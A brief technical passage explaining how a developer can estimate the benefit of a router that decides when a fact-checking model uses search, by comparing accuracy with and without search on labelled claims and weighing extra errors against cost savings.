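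Before building a router, a developer can measure the possible gain by checking a few hundred labelled claims both with and without search. Routing can improve on the accuracy of searching every time by at most the share of claims that the model judges correctly alone but wrongly with search. If that share is close to zero, a router can still save money, and the developer can set its threshold by deciding how many extra errors to accept for the savings.
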